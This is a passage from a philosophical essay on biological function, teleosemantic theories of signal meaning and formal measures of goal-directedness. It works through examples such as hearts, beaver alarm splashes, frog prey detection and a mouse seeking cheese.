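This graph supports a distinction like Sober's. Dai and colleagues call a trait directly selected if it has an arrow into S, and indirectly selected if it affects S only through other traits. If blood flow has an arrow into S, it is directly selected and the beat is indirectly selected. If the sound has no path to S, it is not involved in selection, however common it becomes. Dai and colleagues also give a procedure that recovers as much of such a graph as the pattern of independent traits allows, even from data on a single generation. It assumes that researchers have measured all the relevant traits and that each trait has its own heritable factor. They accept that the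 second assumption simplifies biology, since genes regulate one another and several may affect the same trait.

### Does an arrow run from pumping back to the heart?

The selected-effects graph had an arrow from the ancestor's offspring to the descendant's heart. The graph of a whole line of descent has no directed path from an ancestor's blood flow to a descendant's heart. If we had weakened an ancestor's circulation without preventing it from having the same offspring, the offspring would have inherited the same genes and grown the same hearts.

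Cummins used this point in 1975 to deny that selection explains why an animal has a part. Single-celled animals called protozoans often have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out excess water when they live in fresh water. A protozoan has the sac because it inherited a genetic plan for one, and the plan would produce the sac whether or not it was useful. Cummins writes that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". Some marine protozoans also have the sac, although excess water is not a problem for them. Cummins takes this as a sign that the sac's presence does not depend on what it does. But a defender of selected effects could reply that marine species may have inherited the sac from ancestors that needed it.

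Sober compares selection to admitting children to a class only if they can read. The admission rule explains why the class contains only readers, but not why any particular child can read. Neander replied that selection over many generations also helped to create later plans, because it made simple hearts common and so gave mutations more opportunities to improve them.

The graph can again include an arrow from pumping to hearts if its variables describe populations. Suppose half the animals in a population have a gene for a heart, each offspring inherits its genes from one parent, and animals with hearts have twice as many offspring as the others. The gene's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one generation and 4/5 after two. If blood flow did not affect reproduction, the share would remain at 1/2. The later share therefore depends on how blood flow affects reproduction, just as a mouse's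 policy depends on where the cheese usually is. In a graph with mechanism variables, an arrow can run from the mechanism of reproduction in earlier generations to the mechanism that produces hearts in later ones.

This arrow explains why hearts are common, but it does not mean that any heart's pumping helped create that same heart. If we merge all the generations into one graph with a single node for hearts and a single node for blood flow, the two claims become indistinguishable. The merged graph contains Wright's loop. It also cannot show a malfunctioning heart whose ancestors pumped well, because the ancestors' blood flow and the descendant's are the same node.

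Merging generations can also give wrong predictions about data. Dai and colleagues contrast evolution with static selection, in which researchers observe only part of a population, as when some people ignore a survey. They prove that evolution can create dependencies that a model of static selection rules out. For example, suppose half the animals in a species have strong hearts and, independently, half have large lungs. Strong hearts give good circulation nine times in ten, and weak hearts one time in ten. An animal has offspring if it has good circulation, large lungs or both. The offspring inherit their parent's heart strength and lung size, but chance affects their circulation afresh. The table shows how many of the animals with good circulation have large lungs.

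| Model | Among those with strong hearts | Among those with weak hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Static selection of the present generation | 50% | 50% |
| One round of selection on the parents | 53% | 91% |

In the static model, an animal with good circulation passes the filter whatever its lung size, so lung size is unrelated to heart strength in this group. In the evolutionary model, an animal with a weak heart probably had a parent with poor circulation. That parent could have had offspring only if it had large lungs, which the animal inherited. A researcher who used the static model might wrongly conclude that heart strength affects lung size. If every offspring were an exact copy of its parent, circulation included, the static model would be correct here.

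The single graph also leaves out changes in what selection favours. Dai and colleagues mention the dark moths of Manchester, whose colour was an advantage while the air was polluted and a disadvantage once it was clean. A theory of selected effects must therefore specify which generations are relevant to a trait's function. Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's functions depend on recent selection.

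### What does the heart contribute?

*Functional Analysis* offers a different definition, which does not try to explain why a part exists. Cummins explains a capacity of a whole system by the simpler capacities of its parts. On an assembly line, a worker's function is whatever they do that helps explain how the line makes its product. The circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste because the heart can pump, so pumping is the heart's function in that explanation. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes this causal-role view and the selected-effects view as the two that have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s.

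The graph needs no ancestors and no loop:

Heart pumps → blood flows → **body transports oxygen and waste**

The last node is in bold because the analyst has chosen it as the capacity to explain. Choosing another capacity can change the heart's function. If a psychologist explained someone's sense of calm by the regular thump of their heart, Cummins would accept that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

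This freedom makes it hard to rule out trivial functions. The circulatory system can also make a characteristic noise at various speeds, and the heart helps to explain how, so the heart seems to have the function of making noise. Cummins replies that such an analysis has little point. Analysing a capacity into the capacities of parts is worthwhile when those capacities are simpler than the original and different in kind, and when the parts have a complex organisation. Explaining one throbbing noise by another meets none of these conditions well. But each condition is a matter of degree, and Cummins concedes that there is no sharp boundary between real functions and pointless ones.

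Malfunction is a more serious difficulty. Under the definition as *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (2023) states it, the heart has the function of pumping partly because it can pump. A heart that can no longer pump does not meet the definition, although we want to say that it is failing at its function. The definition also has trouble excluding accidental benefits. Cummins observes that adrenaline speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, and he uses this example against theories that define functions by their contribution to health. But an analysis of how the body burns fat could mention adrenaline, which would then have a function relative to that analysis.

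The definition suits many biologists' purposes. Cummins points out that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, anatomists would still explain how their wings let them fly. But like the logicians' definition of a sufficient means, the definition only covers what a part is good for once somebody has chosen an end.

### A part that helps to maintain itself

Mossio and colleagues want an account that explains both why the heart exists and what it contributes now. They object that a selected-effects function gives no information about the present body because it depends only on history. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) disputes how much this matters. She accepts that such functions have no causal power of their own in the body, but argues that they still help physiologists explain how complex bodies operate.

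The alternative starts from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves. A heart keeps blood flowing, the blood keeps the rest of the body alive, and the body supplies and repairs the heart. With dates on the variables, this is not a cycle:

Heart on Monday → blood flow on Monday → living body on Tuesday → heart on Tuesday

This resembles the selected-effects graph, but all of it takes place within one life. According to Mossio and colleagues, a trait has a function in a system if three conditions hold:

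1. The trait helps to maintain the system's organisation.
2. The system's organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system produces several different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The third condition excludes a candle flame. A flame maintains itself by vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen, but it does not build separate parts for these tasks. The second condition excludes oxygen, which helps keep the body alive, because the body does not make it. Mossio and colleagues call oxygen useful rather than functional.

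Ordinarily, the heart sound fails the first condition. If someone could silence a heart without weakening it, the body would keep working. But Mossio and colleagues allow that making a noise might become a secondary function of the heart in a society where doctors use the noise to diagnose disease. The diagnosis keeps the patient alive, so the patient's body continues to maintain the heart. They treat a nose that supports glasses in the same way. In their theory, how often a contribution occurs doesn't matter, so some lucky benefits that selected-effects theories exclude count as functions.

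A malfunctioning heart meets the second and third conditions but not the first. To say that it has failed, rather than never had a function, we have to compare the body with others of the same class. Pumping is the function of hearts in bodies organised like this one. The comparison is easy for human bodies and harder for systems when nobody agrees on how to classify them.

The account makes claims about function easier to test, because physiologists can intervene on a living body but not on its ancestors. When a trait no longer serves the purpose it evolved for, selected-effects theories generally still assign it the old function, whereas Mossio and colleagues hold that it has lost that function.

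Reproductive organs are the obvious problem, because they don't help to maintain the animal that has them. Cummins gives the example of certain salmon, which die as a result of reproducing. Mossio and colleagues suggest that the organs help to maintain a larger system of successive generations, which in turn produces new animals with the same organs. They acknowledge that this needs a fuller theory, which *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) sets out to develop. Extending the causal loop across generations makes the account look more like the historical theories it was meant to replace, although it depends on the continuing organisation of the lineage and not on past competition between variants.

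### The heart from the swamp

In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, an exact copy of a person forms by chance in a swamp. The copy's heart pumps blood as well as the original's. Ramana and colleagues discuss a copy of Ramana, and agree that its heart seems to have the function of pumping. Selected-effects theories imply that the heart has no function, because the copy has no ancestors. Under Cummins's definition, the heart has this function as soon as it forms, because it can pump. Under the organisational account, it has the function at least from the time the body has begun to repair it.

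The two hearts have the same present causal graph. Any intervention would affect both in the same way, so no experiment on the hearts alone could show which has a history. If function depends on history, we cannot determine a heart's function from its present causal structure.

Ramana concludes that evolution explains how something as unlikely as a working pump came to exist, but not what about the pump gives it a function. Ramana would say the same of tools, and holds that a hammer in itself has the function of driving nails and has always had the function of holding doors open too. Steve thinks a hammer's function depends on people's intentions, but that most philosophers would not say this about hearts. Steve also distinguishes functions that benefit the system itself, such as pumping, from other functions, which is close to the organisational account.

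To test the idea that function lies in the thing itself, Steve imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere. John replies that the pile acquires the purpose of fitting together when Steve gathers it. He accepts that, on any view that looks only at the thing, the same pieces would also be supposed to fit together if the tide had washed them into a pile by chance. He reasons that such a pile is far more likely to result from someone's efforts than from chance, though this difference shrinks as the pieces drift apart. He also expresses the idea as a test of how briefly we can describe the pile. Steve doubts that looking optimised for something is the same as being supposed to do it.

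*Teleosemantics & Swampman* calls the two options historical and structural optimisation, and treats the choice between them as largely open. The historical option excludes coincidences, but this means the swamp heart has no function. If we use the structural option instead, the swamp heart has a function, but so must other coincidences, such as the driftwood.

Defenders of the historical theory have reasons not to worry about the Swampman case. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* reports that the philosopher David Papineau compares their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining a different chemical that behaves exactly like water doesn't refute that discovery. Millikan distinguishes her project from an analysis of how people ordinarily use the word "function", so a clash with ordinary judgments about an impossible case counts for less against it. These replies are fair if the aim is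 to explain the traits of real organisms. They are less helpful to someone who wants to know what an unfamiliar device is for and has no record of where it came from.

### How people judge function

Psychologists have tested whether people rely on history or on present structure. Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman (2004), in *Assessing the Causal Structure of Function*, ran seven experiments with descriptions of people using objects. They proposed that people judge an object's function with a causal model that has two branches:

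- Design history → physical structure → outcome
- User's goal → user's action → outcome

They varied the information about these causes and asked participants to judge the object's function. When the descriptions fully specified the object's structure and the user's action, its design history and the user's goal had no effect on the judgments. When the structure or the action was unclear, participants used the history or the goal to fill in what was missing. Someone using such a graph to predict the outcome should reason this way. If we know that an object is a bundle of absorbent cloth on a stick, learning that its maker meant it to be a mop doesn't change how well we should expect it to soak up water.

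In *Functional Explanation and the Function of Explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) instead tested when people accept that something exists, or has some property, because of what it does. Their five experiments took Wright's theory as a starting point. Participants accepted such explanations only when the function had played a causal role in bringing about the thing to be explained, so history did matter here. But a causal role was not enough for every participant. The second experiment showed that this was not because participants had misunderstood the causal structure of the stories, and the last three showed that the process also had to follow a general, predictable pattern.

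The two results are compatible, because the first study asked what an object's function is and the second asked whether a function explains why something is there. People's answers to the first question resemble Cummins's definition, and their answers to the second resemble Wright's with an extra condition. That condition would handle Boorse's counterexample of the leaking hose, where the leak helps to keep itself in existence only because the gas happened to knock out the one person about to repair it.

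## Can a causal graph say what a signal is about?

A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger, so a splash when there is none is a false alarm. A causal graph can show what makes beavers splash and how other beavers respond, but there is no obvious way for it to show what the splash is about or when it is false. Teleosemantics is the theory that a signal or mental state gets its meaning from the function of the systems that produce and use it. A splash can mean danger when there is none, much as a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping.

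### Why causes and correlations are not enough

The simplest causal proposal is that a signal means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the crude causal theory. Suppose a falling branch sometimes startles a beaver into splashing. The splash would then mean "danger or a falling branch" and be true in either case. Every apparent mistake would add another cause to the signal's meaning, so no signal could ever be false. People can also think about things that have not caused their thoughts, such as tomorrow.

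Correlation has a different problem because it is symmetric. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the amount is the same in both directions. If splashes carry half a bit of information about danger, danger carries half a bit about splashes, even though the splash is about the danger and not the reverse.

In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville show that mutual information also fails to distinguish a signal that affects the receiver from one that doesn't. In their example, a cue in an organism's environment is on 20% of the time. A sender copies the cue into two channels, but only the first reaches the receiver, which acts when that channel is on. In observational data, each channel carries about 0.72 bits of information about the act. If experimenters set the channels themselves, the first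 still carries 0.72 bits and the second carries none.

We can therefore use interventions to identify the signals that guide action, but not to determine what those signals mean. For example, other beavers dive after a startled beaver's splash just as they do after a real warning.

### Functions for the sender and the receiver

Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, draw the basic model of teleosemantics as a causal graph. For the beavers, it has two paths to the same effect:

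- Danger → sender → splash → receiver → survival
- Danger → survival

The receiver's function is to bring about the effect, in this case by diving. Whether diving helps depends on whether there is danger, which the receiver cannot observe directly. The sender's function is to help by producing a signal that the receiver can respond to. Both functions come from a history in which such behaviour succeeded, either through natural selection or through learning, as when a rat presses a lever because doing so has brought food.

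These functions determine two kinds of content. The descriptive content is what must be true of the world for the receiver's response to succeed in the way it is supposed to. The directive content is the effect the receiver is supposed to bring about. The splash therefore means both "there is danger" and, roughly, "get to safety". Its descriptive content is false if there is no danger, whatever caused the splash.

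The model comes from Millikan, whose theory does not require signals to be reliable. Suppose nine splashes in ten are false alarms, each wasted dive lowers a beaver's fitness by 1, and each escape from real danger raises it by 50. Ten dives then bring a net gain of 41, so selection favours diving. Only the escapes explain this gain, so the splash means danger. The escapes also required oxygen, but oxygen is present whether or not a beaver splashes, so several of Millikan's interpreters would leave it out of the meaning.

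David Papineau applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys in *Teleosemantics* (2016). Vervets run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake respectively, because those are the predators to which the responses are appropriate.

Fred Dretske started from the sender instead. In his theory, a signal *indicates* a state only if it makes that state certain, so nothing can indicate a danger that is not there. But a signal can have the function of indicating danger and fail to do so. Dretske saw a difficulty with this in certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet can draw them upwards, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate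 the local magnetic field. Dretske proposed that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states with a definite meaning, which seems to exclude senses that work from birth.

Nicholas Shea's more recent theory does not need a separate sender and receiver, which may be hard to find in a highly interconnected brain. It starts with an outcome that a system produces in response to several kinds of input. Selection, learning or the system's own survival must also have stabilised that outcome. The system's internal parts represent features of the world if the system produces the outcome by exploiting a relation, such as a correlation, between those parts and those features.

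### A game with two states

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of signalling in *Convention* (1969). Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, recall that he started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code in the American Revolution, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well.

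Suppose danger and safety are equally likely for the beavers. The sender can splash or stay silent, and the receiver can dive or go on feeding. Both beavers get 1 if the receiver dives in danger or feeds in safety, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average payoff for each pair of rules.

| Sender's rule | Receiver dives on a splash, feeds on silence | Receiver dives on silence, feeds on a splash | Receiver ignores the signal |
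|---|---|---|---|
| Splash only in danger | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Splash only in safety | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same signal always | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the two cells with a payoff of 1, a beaver that changed its rule alone would do worse. The splash means danger in one of these cells and safety in the other. If the sender splashes only in danger but the receiver dives on silence, a splash is still a sure sign of danger, yet the receiver always does the wrong thing. So the information a signal carries about the world does not depend on whether anyone uses it successfully.

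The payoffs favour both codes equally, so something else must determine which one the beavers use. Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection or simple learning could also establish a code. For example, suppose 60% of beavers splash for danger and 40% splash for safety, and each beaver responds to splashes according to its own code. Beavers meet at random and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The first group succeeds in 60% of its meetings and the second in 40%, so the first group's share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. It reaches 84% in the next generation and 96% in the one after. If the first group had started at 40%, the splash would have come to mean safety.

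Once a signaling code is established among beavers, the present causal graph shows when they splash and how they respond to a splash, and the payoffs show that these rules work well together. The history shows that beavers follow the rules because the rules have worked in the past. Two beavers whose rules matched by chance would have the same graph and payoffs, but under most versions of teleosemantics their first splash would mean nothing, just as the states of a swamp duplicate would mean nothing.

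### When is a signal false?

Skyrms defines a signal's content by how it changes the probabilities of different states. Birch argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that this account must be modified to accommodate misrepresentation. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) keep a version of Skyrms's account as "informational content" and add "functional content", which depends on the payoffs that keep a signalling system stable.

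They illustrate the difference with males that display to females. A male gets 2 if he mates and 1 if not. A female gets 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality male and 1 for refusing. The display costs high-quality males 0.25 and low-quality males 0.5. In one equilibrium, all the high-quality males display and so do some of the low-quality ones. Half of the displaying males are of high quality, and females accept half of those that display. Nobody can gain by changing:

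- A low-quality male who displays averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 1, which he would also get without displaying.
- A female who accepts a displaying male averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, which she would also get by refusing.

The display rules out neither kind of male, so its informational content includes no definite claim that could be false. To find its functional content, Shea and colleagues look for states in which the response gives both animals more than the 1 each would get without any signals. Mating does this only when the male is high-quality, so the display means "high quality". It is false when a low-quality male makes it, and he deceives the female if she then mates with him.

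The definition has an odd result in another of their games, which has three equally likely states but only two signals. The first signal is sent in two of the states, and the response to it has a payoff of 7 in one and 4 in the other. Without signals, the best average payoff is also 4. The payoff is higher than this only in the first state, so that state is the signal's whole functional content. The signal should then be false in the second state, even though both players are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues do not count it as false.

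If the second payoff were 4.1, the signal would mean "the first or second state" and would be true in both. The weights would hardly change, with the first state's share falling from 100% to about 97%. The problem comes from turning these weights into a claim that must be either true or false. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to formalise functional content.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

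A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. Its visual system sends a signal, and the system that controls its tongue receives it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what this signal means. They mostly agree about how it helped the frog's ancestors:

Small dark moving thing → light on the retina → signal → snap → nutrition → survival

The thing's food value also has an arrow into nutrition. If the thing was a fly, that explains both its appearance and its food value. The proposed meanings come from different points in this graph, and which one we choose determines when the frog counts as mistaken.

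| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| A small edible beetle | False | True | True |
| A pellet rolling past | False | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand | False | False | False |

The last case can happen when a frog has brain damage.

Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, says that the most common reply uses Sober's distinction between selection of objects and selection for properties, but that this reply has come under serious attack. The distinction helps to exclude "fly", because an equally nutritious beetle would have fed the frogs' ancestors just as well. It does not decide between the other two answers, because both properties mattered. The ancestors would not have snapped at something that looked different, and snapping at something inedible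 would not have fed them.

Millikan holds that the frog's signal is about food. The receiver's function is to feed the frog, and it can do this in the normal way only if there is food in front of the frog. This also explains why the signal is not about light on the retina, since that light does not feed the frog.

Critics object that the same reasoning makes the meaning too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy one if a crow were nearby. The signal might then mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system cannot have the function of tracking such conditions, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about them. This reply relies on what the sender can detect, which is the starting point of Neander's theory.

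Neander's answer is "small dark moving thing". On her theory, a sensory signal means C if two conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing the signal in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured responding to something closer to the senses, such as light, that was because responding to it was a means to responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement, but not to food value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to food value. The second condition excludes light on the retina by applying the distinction between means and ends to the history of selection.

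A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski illustrates the disagreement between Millikan and Neander. Creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that lets them detect red. They enjoy seeing it, so they climb a hill each morning to look for it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. Millikan accepts that on her theory their inner state means something like "no snorf here", whereas on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski observes that the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf. Millikan can call this a mistake, so the example does not refute her theory. The two theories predict the same behaviour and differ only in whether they count it as an error.

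Neander's answer fits how vision scientists explain the way a frog picks out its prey, and Millikan's explains why snapping at prey keeps frogs alive. We could accept both, as Shea and colleagues do with their two kinds of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers instead consider the content of the frog's signal indeterminate and see no harm in that.

Desires raise a similar problem. According to Papineau, the content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and a belief is true if actions based on it would satisfy the desires behind them. But a desire for food leads to eating, then to nutrition and then to offspring, and selection favoured the desire for all of these effects, so the history of selection alone does not determine which one is the end. Papineau tries to single out the most immediate effect that counts as the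 desire's specific function, though critics doubt that this fully solves the problem.

### Optimising a map

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski gives a more general version of the theory, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. Being about something is therefore one kind of purpose. This explains why a map is about its territory and not the reverse, although each carries the same information about the other. A mapmaker redraws the map when a river changes course, but nobody moves the river to match an old map.

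This is more than a causal arrow from the territory to the map. Sunlight may fade a map, but the faded colours are not about the sunlight, because nobody chose them to match it. Demski also contrasts the theory with the idea that a map is about whatever it fits best. Someone who arrives blindfolded in Paris and believes they are in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of their surroundings. The picture is still about those surroundings, even though it fits them badly.

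Lying is harder to explain, because liars choose their words to produce a belief rather than to reflect the facts. Demski therefore doubts that an utterance has a single meaning, and distinguishes what a speaker wants the audience to believe from what the words mean in the wider linguistic community. Demski hopes such distinctions will help people judge whether AI systems are honest. One worry is that an agent who chooses every statement for its consequences would never optimise for accuracy, so its statements would mean nothing. Demski replies that such an agent could still pursue accuracy as a means to its other goals.

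Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- **A regress.** If a symbol's meaning depends on what its maker was trying to reflect, we have to interpret the maker's mind, and then whatever shaped that mind. One reply was that some optimisation, such as evolution, does not require a mind.
- **Commands and desires.** People try to make their beliefs fit the world, but they try to make the world fit their desires. A builder changes the house to match the blueprint. Demski agreed that a complete account should cover both directions.
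- **The word "reflect".** One reader thought it did much of the work in the definition and sounded like the correspondence that Demski had criticised.

The third objection seems right. Optimisation explains why the map has to match the territory, but not which features of the map should match which features of the territory. Millikan's theory includes a rule for this matching. For example, the time and place of a splash correspond to the time and place of the danger, and the length and direction of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar.

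### Meaning from the organism's own activity

Rama (2023), in *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics*, objects to basing meaning on past selection. Some philosophers of biology hold that natural selection is a statistical summary of many individual lives and deaths, not a cause. Rama argues that if they are right, selection cannot provide the causal explanation of meaning that teleosemantics is meant to offer. A defender of Millikan could reply that each ancestor's escape was a cause, even if "selection" is only a name for the total.

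Rama's alternative, agential teleosemantics, bases functions on what organisms do during their own lives. An organism constantly adjusts its development and behaviour to stay alive in its circumstances, and its parts acquire functions from the roles they play in this activity. A signal can still be false, because a part can fail to do what it developed to do.

Rama offers this as a sketch, without a theory of functions, but points to Mossio and colleagues' organisational account as one possibility. Rama also leaves open whether a signal's content depends on what the sender responds to or on what the receiver needs. Basing functions on the frog's own life would not answer that question, because the frog gets its food by responding to small dark moving things.

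## How far can behaviour alone separate means from ends?

Someone who finds an unfamiliar robot may know nothing about its history or inner workings, and can only watch what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that behaviour alone can justify attributing goals to a system, as long as the goals help to predict what it does. Researchers have turned this idea into several mathematical tests, which can provide evidence that a system is pursuing something. But in a single unchanging environment, the tests often cannot distinguish an end from a means to it.

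### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict a system's behaviour, and *Grokking the Intentional Stance* illustrates them with a housekeeping robot. On the physical stance, we work from the robot's materials and the laws of physics. On the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that the robot works as designed. On the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. If it wants clean floors and has seen crumbs in the kitchen, we expect it to go to the kitchen.

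For Dennett, having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable in this way. He imagines Martians intelligent enough to predict human society from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to humans, so whether the stance is worth taking depends partly on the observer. But they would be missing a real pattern, because attributing beliefs and desires lets an observer predict a great deal from a simple description. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, similarly treats attributing agency as a form of compression that people choose for its predictive power.

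Dennett's rules cover means as well as ends. Under them, we should attribute to a system a desire for whatever it believes is the best means to the other things it desires. But an observer can apply this rule only after working out what those other things are.

Many goals fit a simple system equally well. Dennett observes that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. A system with richer senses and more ways to act is harder to reinterpret like this, because its internal organisation fits a particular environment more closely.

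*Folk-Psychological Explanations* sets a stricter condition, that a goal explanation is genuine only if it unites cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. The thermostat fails because one physical account covers everything it does. A cook who boils water in a kettle, in a pan and over a campfire would pass, since the three methods have little in common mechanically. However, the goal that unites them is boiling water, which the cook wants only as a means to tea.

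### Agent or device?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe an earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that expresses the stance as a calculation. An observer compares the hypothesis that a system is a goal-directed agent with the hypothesis that it is just a device. The agent hypothesis covers many possible utility functions and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. It assumes that an agent usually takes the best action and sometimes acts at random. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour.

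Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese in all ten trials, with the cheese on a random side each time. An agent that wants cheese and goes the right way nine times in ten would do this with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A device that moves at random would do it with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the agent hypothesis is now over 99%.

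Treating the mouse as a device that moves towards the smell of cheese predicts its behaviour at least as well as treating it as an agent that wants cheese. The observer's conclusion then depends on which hypothesis they considered more probable at the start. The same applies to two agent hypotheses that predict the same moves, such as "wants cheese" and "wants to be where it smells of cheese".

### Describing behaviour briefly

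In *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a test based on compression. We can ask what a thing is for if its shortest description models it as the result of optimising for something, as with the driftwood sphere. A system is an agent in the basic sense if we can briefly describe it as choosing its outputs to make its surroundings look optimised for a consistent goal. Thermostats qualify, and so do *E. coli* bacteria, which tumble and swim differently from different starting points but end up near the sugar each time.

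Suppose the mouse makes 100 moves, each to the left or right. Recording them one by one takes 100 bits. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, and we already know where the cheese was each time, a short rule can replace the whole record. If the mouse goes towards the cheese only 80 times in 100, the rule still helps, because a code can use fewer bits for the more common case. The record then takes about 72 bits, plus the rule.

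Wentworth had earlier connected compression with utility in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). Any utility function has a corresponding code that gives shorter descriptions to states with higher utility. If a finished house has 2 more units of utility for a builder than a pile of lumber, its description can be 2 bits shorter. Raising expected utility is then the same as shortening the expected description.

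This applies to every utility function, so it does not help us choose between them. A builder who wants a house also makes the site easier to describe in a code that favours nails in planks, and in one that favours sawdust. The nails are a means and the sawdust is a side effect, but both appear wherever houses are built.

### A goal for every system

An observer who is free to choose both a system's goal and its beliefs can always find a pair that fits its behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* for systems that receive inputs and produce outputs in steps. They attribute to a system an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

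Some of these attributions are trivial because the system would succeed whatever it did, which makes any behaviour optimal. A more informative attribution makes the system's actual behaviour the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an attribution exists exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing after the same history. Even then, other attributions may also fit.

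The environment in the attribution is the one the system "believes" it is in, which may not be the real one. Someone who performs magical rites might want health and believe the rites bring it, or might want to perform the rites for their own sake. The same behaviour is optimal in both cases, but the rites are a means in the first and an end in the second.

Goals also affect which beliefs an observer should attribute to an agent. Suppose a castaway sends distress signals and can never find out whether anyone has received them. The nearest receiver is equally likely to be on or off, and if it is on, it picks up each signal half the time. After one signal, the castaway has learned nothing, so the probability that the receiver is on should still be 1/2. But if that signal got through, the castaway has already succeeded and later choices make no difference. The castaway should therefore choose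 as if the signal had failed, which makes the probability that the receiver is on 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3.

McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering and prove that an attribution remains permissible if the observer updates it this way. They also show how to construct a different attribution that updates by the ordinary rule and gives every policy the same chance of success. The castaway's behaviour therefore does not determine which beliefs the castaway has.

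### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues keep the environment fixed and ask how well a goal predicts behaviour in it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, gives a score instead of a yes or no. They start with a causal graph in which some variables are possible decisions, and a utility function that the decisions might serve. An agent can have a goal without pursuing it perfectly, so for each level of success an agent could achieve, they predict the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

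For a single decision, this policy has the form:

P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / sum of the same expression over all available actions

The number β represents how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. The score uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best:

Score = average of [log P(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

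The subtracted term is the score of a random guess. If there are several decisions, the score adds up their contributions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees that the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 for going towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then:

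0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. These scores measure the same saving as compression, since the 28 bits saved over 100 moves are 0.28 bits per move, or 0.19 in natural-log units.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. The score is zero for anything the decision cannot affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to distinguish pursuit from avoidance could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

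This correction does not solve the smoking puzzle. Suppose someone smokes on 80% of occasions, and smoking always causes both pleasure and lung damage. A desire for pleasure and a desire for lung damage predict the same behaviour, so the smoker scores 0.19 for both. The measure gives a side effect the same score as the end when the two always occur together.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in the mouse's causal graph only if someone has labelled the mechanisms. The score that MacDermott and colleagues propose is the same with or without labels, but it measures behaviour only in the situations that the system actually meets.

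### Four squares or one?

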